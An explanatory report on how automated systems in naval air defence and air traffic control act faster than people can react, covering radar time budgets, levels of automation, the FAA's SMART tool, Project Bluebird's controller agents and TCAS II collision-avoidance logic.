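# Automated decisions faster than human reaction in air traffic control and naval warfare, and how they are overseen

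## When is a machine's decision too fast for a person?

Air traffic control and naval air defence both rely on computers that detect a danger, choose a response and sometimes carry it out within seconds. Airliners carry TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic controllers and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, links radar, computers and missiles, and the crew can set it to engage some targets without a separate order for each one. Controllers also use slower systems that process flight plans and predict conflicts between aircraft.

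Speed is only one reason to automate such work. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) attributed the pressure to automate to the need for safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology, and the wish to support the controller. A machine may act faster than a person, handle more data than a person can follow, or act without a person's approval, and any one of these can occur without the others. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes software that computes airline flight plans from winds, aircraft weight, traffic, landing slots, crew hours and passenger connections. These plans aren't needed within seconds, but the dispatcher who receives one mostly cannot see how the software produced it. The difficulty with TCAS II is speed. Its advice rests on only a few measurements of nearby aircraft, but the pilot, who normally still has to fly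 the manoeuvre, has only seconds to respond.

### The time budget

The time budget is the number of seconds between the first detection of a danger and the last moment when action can avert it. A person gets only part of this time, because the sensor needs some to establish a track (a series of detections that the computer attributes to one object) and the response needs some to start.

Take a ship whose radar first detects a missile at distance D. The missile approaches at speed v. The ship's interceptor flies at average speed u and has to meet the missile no closer than distance R, because debris from a very near interception can still damage the ship. Then:

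time budget = (D − R)/v − R/u

The first term is the time the missile takes to reach the meeting point, and the second is the time the interceptor takes to get there. The difference is the latest useful moment for launch, counted from detection, so tracking, computing and launching must all fit within that time.

For a low-flying missile, the shape of the Earth sets the largest possible D. As Rumbaugh (2021) explains, cruise missiles stay hidden behind the horizon from surface radars until they draw close. A line of sight that grazes a sphere of radius r from a height h has a length of about √(2rh). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers usually enter 4/3 of the Earth's true radius, a convention that RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon Line of Sight* sets out. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, the horizon then lies at about 4.12√h. Radar and missile each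 have a horizon of their own, and the two distances add up:

D ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 m from about 28 km away. Sound travels at roughly 340 metres per second, so a missile at Mach 0.9 covers that distance in about 90 seconds and one at Mach 2.5 in about 32.

Those are times to impact, and the time available for a decision is shorter. Suppose that the interceptor averages Mach 2 and must meet the missile at 5 km, and that the machinery needs 10 seconds to track, compute and launch. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses 10 seconds as a system's reaction time in a textbook example.

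| | Missile at Mach 0.9 | Missile at Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from radar horizon to ship | 90 s | 32 s |
| Time budget | 67 s | 19 s |
| Left for a person | 57 s | 9 s |

The inputs are illustrative and would differ on a real ship, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The faster missile flies almost three times as fast as the slower one but leaves the person only a sixth as much time, because the machinery takes 10 seconds in both cases.

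The 28 km detection range is also close to a best case. Radar echoes from nearby land and the small radar signature of modern missiles shorten it further, according to Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Doubling the radar's height to 40 m with a taller mast adds under 8 km, or about 9 seconds against the Mach 2.5 missile.

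Newer missiles leave even less time. *They both fly low and move fast*, a post on the blog Isegoria, quotes the US Navy as saying that a low-flying hypersonic missile may hit as little as 10 seconds after it crosses the radar horizon. This figure is second-hand, but it fits the formula, since a missile at Mach 8 would cross 28 km in about that time. The same passage gives several minutes of warning for weapons on a ballistic path, which climb high enough for a ship's radar to see them early.

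A missile that takes minutes to arrive can still leave a crew only seconds to decide how to respond. In an interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said the Houthis' anti-ship ballistic missiles travel at about 3,000 miles an hour. Their range is about 300 miles, so the longest flight would last around six minutes. But CBS News reported that destroyer crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon.

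### How long people take

Two airliners flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots, approach at a combined 960 knots and close a gap of 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) in 19 seconds.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 circular, *AC 90-48D CHG 1*, estimates that the average person needs 12.5 seconds to react to another aircraft on a collision course, including 0.1 seconds to see an object and 1.0 to recognise it as an aircraft. Becoming aware of the collision course takes another 5 seconds, according to *Training Tip*, an article from AOPA, the US pilots' association. The remaining 6.4 seconds cover choosing a manoeuvre, moving the controls and waiting for the aircraft to respond, so the total is not purely human reaction time. The FAA replaced the circular in 2022 but kept the estimate, according to the General Aviation News article *Rash of mid-air collisions leads FAA to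 update see and avoid AC* (2022), which also reported that the eyes need another 1 to 2 seconds to refocus from the instrument panel to an aircraft a mile away.

A pilot who is already looking in the right direction and spots the other airliner at 5 nautical miles has about 6 seconds to spare. At 3.3 nautical miles, the margin is zero. Even 5 nautical miles is optimistic, because a 35 m wingspan seen from that distance covers about a fifth of a degree, less than half the width of the full Moon. The FAA warned that small or fast objects could pose a serious threat to pilots who can detect them only by eye.

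The pilot's 12.5 seconds do not apply directly to a warship. An officer in a combat information centre reads displays, does not have to turn an aircraft, and may have rehearsed the situation many times. But the officer must also decide whether the object is hostile, which a pilot on a collision course does not have to do. If noticing and understanding what is happening also take about 6 seconds on a warship, the crew facing the Mach 2.5 missile has 3 seconds left to choose a response.

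### Speed, data and workload

Reaction speed is only one limit on what people can handle. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists shorter decision cycles alongside growing amounts of data and a growing number of systems to manage. Any one of these can overwhelm a person, even when the others are manageable.

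A person can have too much data to handle even when there is ample time. *Beyond the horizon* (Taylor, 2025) describes naval radar screens that show hundreds of contacts, any of which may be a seabird or part of a drone attack. It also describes software that separates threats from false alarms in seconds, where the work used to take minutes. A person could judge any one of these contacts but would struggle to keep judging all of them as they move. Ousborne observes that coastal waters make this harder because airliners and merchant ships crowd the picture, and the crew must tell hostile, neutral and friendly tracks apart.

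The number of simultaneous tasks also limits what a person can handle. Human-factors researchers define mental workload as the relation between the attention a task demands and the attention a person has available. Two operators can perform equally well while one has attention to spare and the other has none, and the difference appears only when another task arrives. Attackers can exploit this by timing missiles to arrive almost together, because a crew that has time to deal with one missile may not have time for the fourth. Ousborne cites French and Swedish manufacturers that advertised missiles that adjust their thrust or route to do this.

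More warning time helps when operators react too slowly, but it does little when their screen shows too many contacts. That problem calls for better sorting of the data, which cannot make anyone choose faster. If neither remedy is enough, the remaining option is for people to make their decisions in advance. Ousborne recommended this for ships in 1993, saying that operators should manage the weapons through rules set beforehand rather than try to react to the threat in real time.

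### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system acts only after a person approves each action. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when no one can approve or stop the system's actions.

Researchers define "in," "on" and "out of the loop" differently. Barshi, a NASA researcher who studies pilots and controllers, reserves "in the loop" for direct control, as when a controller at a busy airport gives one clearance after another. He counts people as out of the loop if they get no feedback on what the machine is doing. By that test, a supervisor who has a stop button but a blank screen is out of the loop. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), a paper on weapons, describes the human on the loop as someone who controls only the planning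 of the automation, which is a weaker role than having the power to stop it.

A lot depends on what the system does when the operator does nothing. Under what Cowen and Williams call management by consent, the system holds fire until the operator approves, so a slow operator may lose the ship. The alternative is management by exception, in which the system fires unless someone objects, and a slow operator may fail to save an airliner that the computer has mistaken for an attacker. Cowen and Williams prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged and so counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. They don't extend this preference to cases where almost no time remains, which is when a warship most needs the automation.

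A supervisor on the loop also needs to notice, understand and choose before the machine has finished acting. Barshi considers this the hardest of the three positions. He compares it to supervising a coffee maker through the night, which would require knowing which state the machine is in, which state comes next, and what could prevent the change. More time does not guarantee success. He attributes the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983 partly to the pilots' failure, despite having hours to notice, to recognise that their autopilot had stayed in heading mode and had not switched to navigation mode.

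### Levels of automation

The loop terms are coarse. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a finer scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), building on earlier work by Sheridan. The right-hand column below shows the equivalent loop terms.

| Level | What the computer does | Person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
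| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop for later actions only |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Out of the loop |
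| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it, the computer, decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

At level 5 the machine waits for a person's approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. The length of the veto period therefore matters. A period of 3 seconds gives a person less time than the FAA allows a pilot just to recognize that a collision is coming.

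Parasuraman and his colleagues added that automation can apply separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A conflict alert, which warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to come too close, automates the first two and leaves the choice and the instruction to the controller. TCAS II also automates the choice, but usually leaves the flying to the pilot. A Phalanx in its automatic mode does all four. Save, Feuerberg and Avia, whose 2012 taxonomy Jones and colleagues discuss, concluded from cockpit and air traffic control cases that no automated system has a single overall level of automation. An officer who must authorise each shot therefore takes part in the choice, but still relies on automated analysis if a computer alone has classified the target as hostile.

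Jones and colleagues used the ten levels to estimate how much automation a given attack would require. They divided the defence against a single threat into 17 decision points and simulated three attacks:

- With 58.65 minutes available, people making every decision themselves (level 1) always succeeded.
- With 9.72 minutes, a mixture of levels 6 to 10 finished in 8.08 minutes on average over 1,000 runs.
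- With 1.51 minutes, each decision could take about 5 seconds, and the defence succeeded only when automation saved more than 97% of the time.

The simulation is better evidence of how little time there is to decide than of the merits of automation. The team assumed perfect detection at maximum range and a fixed link between the level of automation and the time saved, so more automation was bound to be faster. They listed the timing of human decisions as future work.

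The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models like this scale may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens in real control rooms. The levels are still useful for recording who does what, but only observing operators can show how well a person at level 6 will use the veto.

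## What do computers decide in air traffic control?

Human controllers still issue the instructions that keep aircraft apart. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues state in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) that no existing system automates a controller's decisions, and that today's tools point out possible conflicts without suggesting how to resolve them. Tools called arrival managers come close to suggesting what to do, because they propose how many minutes each flight should lose before landing, but the controller still chooses how to delay the flight.

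The main advantage of computers on the ground is that they can check far more pairs of aircraft than people can. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, with 5,500 in the air at peak times (Eadicicco, 2025, *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*). Those 5,500 aircraft form about 15 million pairs. A computer can immediately discard most of them because the aircraft are far apart, but no group of people could go through the list every few seconds. Air traffic services make the job manageable for people by dividing the sky into sectors, so a controller with 15 aircraft has 105 pairs to consider.

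### One flight through the system

The software differs between countries, but it performs much the same functions for an airliner everywhere. The look-ahead times below are typical, and each air traffic service chooses its own settings.

| Function | What the computer does | How far ahead | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-plan processing | Checks the route and sends the plan to each sector | Hours | Airline corrects a rejected plan |
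| Traffic-flow management | Compares expected traffic with capacity | Hours or more | Traffic managers delay or reroute flights |
| Radar data fusion | Merges sensor reports into one track per aircraft | Shows the present only | Controller reads the display |
| Trajectory prediction | Projects the flight along its planned route | About 20 minutes | Controllers plan around predicted conflicts |
| Conflict alert | Extends the current tracks of two aircraft | About 2 minutes | Controller instructs one or both pilots |
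| Low-altitude warning | Compares a track with terrain and obstacles | About 30 seconds | Controller warns the pilot |
| Runway alert | Detects conflicting movements on or near a runway | Under a minute | Tower controller, sometimes the pilot directly |

Several hours before departure, the airline files a flight plan. The computer checks the route, estimates when the aircraft will reach each point on it, and sends the plan to the sectors along the way. Traffic managers look at the total demand on airports and sectors. If too many flights will arrive at once, they may hold the flight at its gate or reroute it.

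Once the aircraft is in the air, London's control centre tracks it by combining primary radar, which picks up echoes from the aircraft's body, secondary radar, which gets replies from its transponder, and the position that the aircraft itself broadcasts. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the merged track gives position, altitude, heading and speed about every 6 seconds. An airliner at 480 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles between updates.

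Trajectory prediction uses the flight plan, the controller's clearances, the forecast wind and a model of how that type of aircraft climbs and descends, so it can allow for a turn the aircraft has not yet started. Busy sectors often have a planning controller as well as the tactical controller who talks to pilots. When a conflict is predicted, the planner can agree a different altitude with the neighbouring sector before the flight arrives.

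Alerts for aircraft near or on the ground leave less time to respond. A low-altitude warning sounds when an aircraft is too close to terrain or soon will be, and the controller then has to radio the pilot. A runway alert warns the tower when, for example, an aircraft is about to land on a runway where another is standing. Some large US airports also have runway status lights, which turn red automatically when a runway is unsafe to enter. These lights signal pilots directly, without going through the controller, and come closer than anything else in the table to acting alone. But they can only signal a pilot to stop, and a pilot needs a controller's clearance to go even when the lights are off.

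### How a conflict alert works, and why it can't look further ahead

In its basic form, a conflict alert assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction. Let **p** be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and **w** its relative velocity. The time until they are closest, and the distance between them at that moment, are:

t = −(**p**·**w**)/(**w**·**w**)

m = |**p** + **w**t|

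The computer raises an alert if it predicts that two aircraft will be too close both horizontally and vertically within the look-ahead time. Carvell and colleagues describe a course that teaches a minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same altitude at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 16 nautical miles west of a crossing point and flying east. The other is 12 nautical miles south of it and flying north. They are 20 nautical miles apart, but the formula predicts they will be only 2.8 nautical miles apart after 1.75 minutes. They will break the 5-mile minimum after about 83 seconds. Within that time, the controller has to understand the alert, choose an instruction and say it, and a pilot has to carry it out.

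A longer look-ahead would give the controller more time, but straight-line predictions get worse with distance. If the computer's estimate of an aircraft's direction is wrong by 2 degrees, the predicted position is off by about 0.6 nautical miles after 2 minutes and 5.6 after 20 minutes, which is more than the separation minimum. Vertical error grows even faster relative to its minimum, since an error of 500 feet a minute in the climb rate adds up to the full 1,000-foot vertical minimum in 2 minutes.

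To catch every real conflict at long range, a computer must also warn about many pairs of aircraft that would have passed safely. Even perfect measurements wouldn't prevent these false alerts, because an aircraft may be about to turn, level off or otherwise change its path. For example, an airliner climbing through 32,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute may have another aircraft flying level above it at 35,000. If the airliner kept climbing at that rate, it would reach 35,000 feet in 90 seconds. But if the controller has cleared it only to 34,000, the pilot will level off with exactly the required separation, and the alert is false. Some aircraft transmit the altitude the pilot has selected, which lets software suppress this kind of alert, but the software may then not warn the controller if the aircraft fails to level off.

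False alarms can make a warning useless or lead someone to switch it off. In 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The FAA had disabled the low-altitude warning in nearly all the airspace around the airport to stop nuisance alarms, and US accident investigators listed this among the contributing factors. The usual compromise for conflict alerts is to sound an alarm only for conflicts predicted within the next couple of minutes and to show longer-range predictions as planning information. If both the planning and the alert fail, the aircraft still have their own collision avoidance equipment.

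### SMART: more data, more time

The FAA's newest software is for traffic-flow management, where people have hours to consider a recommendation. On 21 September 2026 the agency launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* described it as an $875 million software overhaul, but according to MeriTalk's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI-Enabled ATC Software*, that is the approximate value of a 12-year contract with Air Space Intelligence that also covers the data platform SMART runs on.

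SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend changes to schedules and routes. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that the aim was to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reported that one of the first planned uses was rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather.

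Traffic managers use the system, not the controllers who talk to pilots. FAA specialists in Washington analyse its output and send recommendations to the agency's command center in Virginia, which forwards them to local facilities. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that managers at those facilities decide whether to adopt them.

Phillip Buckendorf, the supplier's chief executive, relied on this arrangement when he said, in an interview carried by KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, that "the machine never makes a decision". He is right in the sense that a person approves each action and can refuse any recommendation, which places SMART at about level 4 on the scale of Parasuraman and his colleagues. But a manager can't rework 200 data streams by hand. A manager who sees only the proposed route has little basis for disagreeing with it, like an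 airline dispatcher who receives a computed flight plan, but at least has time to ask for reasons.

A bad recommendation would most likely cause delays. It could also affect safety indirectly, by sending more aircraft into a sector than its controller can comfortably handle.

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, demanded on launch day that the FAA suspend SMART. Common Dreams's *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that he accused the agency of using his constituents as "guinea pigs" and said he had learned that controllers had no part in the design and no training before the launch. Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports that a talk with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of his worries. Beyer still co-led a letter in October asking for a pause. FedScoop's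 *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes him as wanting controller feedback and independently verified tests before deployment.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, told NPR that it had not taken part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not comment on the software's effect on the workforce. The union declined to endorse SMART but did not find it unsafe.

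Some of the criticism of SMART seems to concern a different kind of software. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reported that 23 House Democrats, in a 13 October request for a federal audit, raised the possibility that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Hallucination usually refers to output invented by generative models, such as chatbots, but SMART uses predictive machine learning, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Predictive models can also be badly wrong, so the lawmakers' questions about test results and performance standards still need answers.

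The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centers on 10 November. According to FAA figures reported by AVweb, SMART had by then contributed to 180 reroutes, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. That is 30 hours of flying time in total, from fewer than four flights a day. The figures don't include a comparison with similar flights that SMART did not affect, so it is unclear how much of the saving was due to the software. They also don't cover cases where managers rejected a recommendation or a reroute made things worse.

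The expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Davis reports that officials said testing and employee training came first. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that validation with airlines was still under way, and he named no benchmarks when a member asked which ones had shown that SMART was ready to expand. As an example of the tool's value, he cited a storm that had forced 19 flights to divert from Reagan National, and said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find other routes. He also said the FAA had kept SMART separate from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart. This limits the harm an error could do but doesn't measure how often the recommendations are good.

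### Project Bluebird: software takes the trainee's exam

Project Bluebird is testing whether software could do the controller's job. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. The original goal, set by NATS, was to build the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials.

The researchers built a digital twin, a simulation of the airspace over much of England and Wales that draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and a live feed. A user can let a program, called an agent, control one sector while the simulation replays real traffic around it. Pepper and colleagues deliberately made the aircraft in that sector behave unpredictably, because an agent trained on perfectly regular flights could fail on real ones, where controllers don't know an aircraft's exact weight, the local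 wind or how promptly a pilot will respond.

For the main test, the team adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives to trainee controllers. Agents could practise on about 30 exercises before taking three unseen 30-minute exam exercises in a fictional sector. Instructors watched each run and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then used their reports to decide whether each skill was satisfactory. A pass requires a satisfactory grade in every skill. The exam left out radio communication and the human-factors part of the course.

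Carvell and colleagues tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that the team drew from interviews with experts and training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient paths that keep aircraft apart.

The table shows which skills the assessor graded as satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
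| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk improved after the developers changed its rules so that it found conflicts sooner and positioned aircraft earlier. Richard Cannon of NATS said in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that one of the agents in the first round lacked the processing power to keep up with the exam in real time, so the team had to limit how far ahead it planned. A computer can quickly check whether two tracks will meet, but searching through possible plans for a whole sector can still take too long.

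The assessor failed both agents on safety because they did not *ensure* separation, although neither let aircraft come closer than the minimum. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, for example by stopping a climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic. An agent that leaves the climb to be corrected later may get the same result in the simulator, but this depends on the radio working and the pilot responding in time. Counting only losses of separation would have missed the six failures to ensure separation and the one unsafe clearance that the assessor noted for Hawk.

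The human grading also has limits. In a separate check, at least seven instructors marked each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The instructors agreed well beyond chance, and about as consistently on agents as on trainees, but they did not always give the same mark. The exam also covers only 90 minutes of simulated traffic per agent, which is too little to estimate how often rare errors occur.

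The team has also used real sectors. In a trial with historical traffic, an agent controlled the airspace from 20,000 to 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the sector above it. Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America* that the Turing Institute called the results "promising". They also describe a shadow trial planned for 2026, in which an agent would receive live data but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft, so researchers could compare its choices with those of the controllers on duty.

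In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) announced two awards for Bluebird but no shadow-trial result. NATS (2026) also reported a more modest use of the digital twin technology, which is to assess applicants for controller training. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), a newer agent will take the same kind of exam, and instructors will also judge whether its instructions use standard wording and follow a coherent logic.

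### Should computers take over separation?

Staff shortages and growing traffic are practical reasons to automate air traffic control. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, and many of those it has work mandatory overtime. NATS expects jet traffic to grow by 2% a year and doubts that its workforce will keep pace. Splitting busy sectors into smaller ones helps only up to a point, because each new boundary adds handovers. Pepper and colleagues argue that better versions of existing tools probably won't be enough and that controlling aircraft will require "a step change in automation". They are developing such automation themselves, but the number of aircraft pairs to keep apart grows faster than the number of aircraft, which supports their view that traffic will eventually exceed what people can handle.

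Software could also find more efficient routes and compare thousands of possible traffic patterns before choosing one. It does not get tired during a night shift.

Critics doubt that AI could cope when something unusual happens. Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller whom Eadicicco interviewed, said stress in a pilot's voice can be the signal that something is wrong, and it was unclear whether AI could detect it. He also expected software that keeps changing to be hard to certify. Speech recognition may eventually weaken the objection about vocal stress, but the wider problem of rare emergencies remains. Bluebird's exam did not test radio communication.

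Keeping a controller on the loop to handle emergencies also has problems. Michael McCormick of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University told Eadicicco that people quickly lose vigilance when they have little to do. Eadicicco also cites a 2005 study in which controllers were more likely to detect incidents manually than with an automated tool that was not fully reliable.

The two main promises of automation, more traffic and a human fallback, also conflict. Suppose software allows a sector to hold 30 aircraft where a controller could manage 15. If the software fails, the controller has to monitor 435 pairs of aircraft instead of 105, with little recent practice and no time to build up a picture of the traffic. A person is a credible fallback only if traffic stays near the level a person can handle, and then automation mainly reduces workload without adding much capacity. Having both more traffic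 and a credible fallback would require a way to thin out traffic safely after a failure without relying on that one controller.

Bluebird's partners don't propose replacing controllers soon. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller would "rightly take a very long time" to regulate, and that the plan was to explore nearer-term uses afterwards, such as decision support. Elsewhere, the system closest to automating control decisions is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that was not yet in operation when Carvell and colleagues wrote. McCormick said in November 2025 that an FAA tool to recommend solutions to controllers was still years from testing.

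Given Bluebird's results, decision support is the more defensible next step, since no agent has yet met the safety standard of a beginner's course. A controller would stay involved in every instruction. But to notice bad suggestions, the controller would still have to work out solutions independently at least some of the time, so the tool would save less work than intended.

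## How do aircraft avoid collisions when the controller cannot?

A conflict alert on the ground helps only if a controller reads it in time and a pilot hears the controller's instruction. TCAS II gives instructions directly to the pilots, so it does not depend on either step.

TCAS followed decades of accidents. Between 1967 and 1987, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, issued 116 recommendations on preventing midair collisions, according to its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The FAA issued its rule requiring TCAS in 1989. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) dates the requirement for certain commercial aircraft to 1993.

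### How TCAS II arrives at an instruction

TCAS II sends out a radio signal about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The system calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay, since each nautical mile adds about 12 millionths of a second to the round trip. The reply also contains the aircraft's altitude. The antenna measures bearing accurately enough to place a symbol on a screen, but not to work out which way the other aircraft is heading, so TCAS II never tells a pilot to turn. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If an aircraft doesn't transmit its altitude, TCAS II can give a warning but not an instruction.

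The computer then estimates the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau. It is the distance r divided by the closing speed v:

τ = r/v

Time is a better trigger for a collision warning than distance. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart have 11 seconds before they meet if they are closing at 960 knots, but 6 minutes if they are closing at 30 knots.

Tau fails when aircraft drift together slowly. At 30 knots of closing speed, a 35-second threshold would not trigger until they were 0.3 nautical miles apart, and a slight turn by either one could then use up the remaining distance at once. TCAS II therefore uses a modified version with a protected distance D:

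τ = (r² − D²)/(r × v)

This value falls to zero when the range r reaches D, so a converging aircraft inside that distance always counts as close. In fast encounters, r is much larger than D, so the correction has little effect.

The computer treats an aircraft as a threat only if it is also close vertically or about to reach the same altitude. Another filter suppresses the instruction if the two aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

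There are two kinds of advisory. A traffic advisory, announced as "Traffic, traffic", warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. They must not manoeuvre because of it. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Slides from the FAA give time thresholds of 20 to 48 seconds for traffic advisories and 15 to 35 for resolution advisories. They depend on altitude:

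| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical gap sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 2,350 to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft |
| 20,000 to 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |
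| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 700 ft |

The warning time is shorter at low altitude because aircraft near airports routinely fly close together, and looking further ahead would cause too many false alarms, as it would with conflict alerts.

To choose a direction, the computer projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. Both projections assume that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and that the aircraft accelerates vertically at a quarter of the force of gravity until it reaches 1,500 feet a minute. The computer normally picks the direction that gives the larger vertical gap at closest approach, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if staying on the same side gives enough room.

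The computer next looks for the mildest instruction that achieves the required gap. A climbing aircraft may only need to level off. The computer receives new measurements every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory. PSA Airlines' manual, which the NTSB quotes, allows pilots 5 seconds to respond to the initial advisory and 2.5 seconds to respond to a strengthened or reversed one.

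If both aircraft climbed, they could still collide, so their computers coordinate by radio. The first computer to identify a threat chooses a direction and sends a message restricting the other aircraft to the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. The pilots take no part in this coordination and hear only "climb" in one cockpit and "descend" in the other. If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS II, only one crew receives an instruction, and the other crew may fly in any direction.

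### A head-on encounter

In this example, the two airliners from earlier are both at 35,000 feet, closing head-on at 960 knots, or 0.27 nautical miles a second. The correction for D is small enough to ignore.

| Time to closest approach | Distance apart | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 48 s | 12.8 nautical miles | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 35 s | 9.3 nautical miles | One crew gets "climb", the other "descend" |
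| 30 s | 8.0 nautical miles | Both pilots start to respond |
| 27 s | 7.2 nautical miles | Both aircraft reach 1,500 ft a minute |
| 0 s | They pass | About 1,420 ft vertically between them |

Each aircraft moves about 40 feet vertically while accelerating, then 25 feet per second for the remaining 27 seconds, for a total of about 710 feet. One crew acting alone would therefore exceed the system's 600-foot separation target at this altitude. When both crews manoeuvre in a coordinated way, the gap doubles, which leaves a margin in case one crew responds late or not at all.

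A single crew that took 10 seconds to respond instead of 5 would gain only about 590 feet of vertical separation, and one that took 15 seconds would gain about 460. The worst case is a crew that responds promptly in the wrong direction. If both aircraft start at the same altitude and descend at the same rate, they gain no separation.

### ACAS X: working out the advice beforehand

Engineers wrote TCAS II as a set of rules and refined it over decades. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) says this logic is hard to modify or adapt to new kinds of sensor data. The rules also rely on a single predicted path, although real aircraft and pilots vary. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) gives noisy sensors and variable pilot behaviour as two reasons a robust system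 is difficult to build.

ACAS X, which the FAA developed with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and other partners, starts from the outcomes. Designers specify how bad each outcome is and how aircraft are likely to move. A computer then calculates the best advisory for every situation, long before any aircraft takes off. The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the action taken and chance. In simplified form, it has four parts:

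- The state consists of the vertical distance between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the seconds left until closest approach and the advisory now in force.
- The actions are to give no advisory or to give one of the possible climb, descend and speed-limiting instructions.
- The transition probabilities describe what may happen in the next second. The other aircraft may start to level off, for example, and a pilot who has not yet responded may begin to.
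- The costs are high for a near collision and low for an advisory, with extra charges for strengthening or reversing one.

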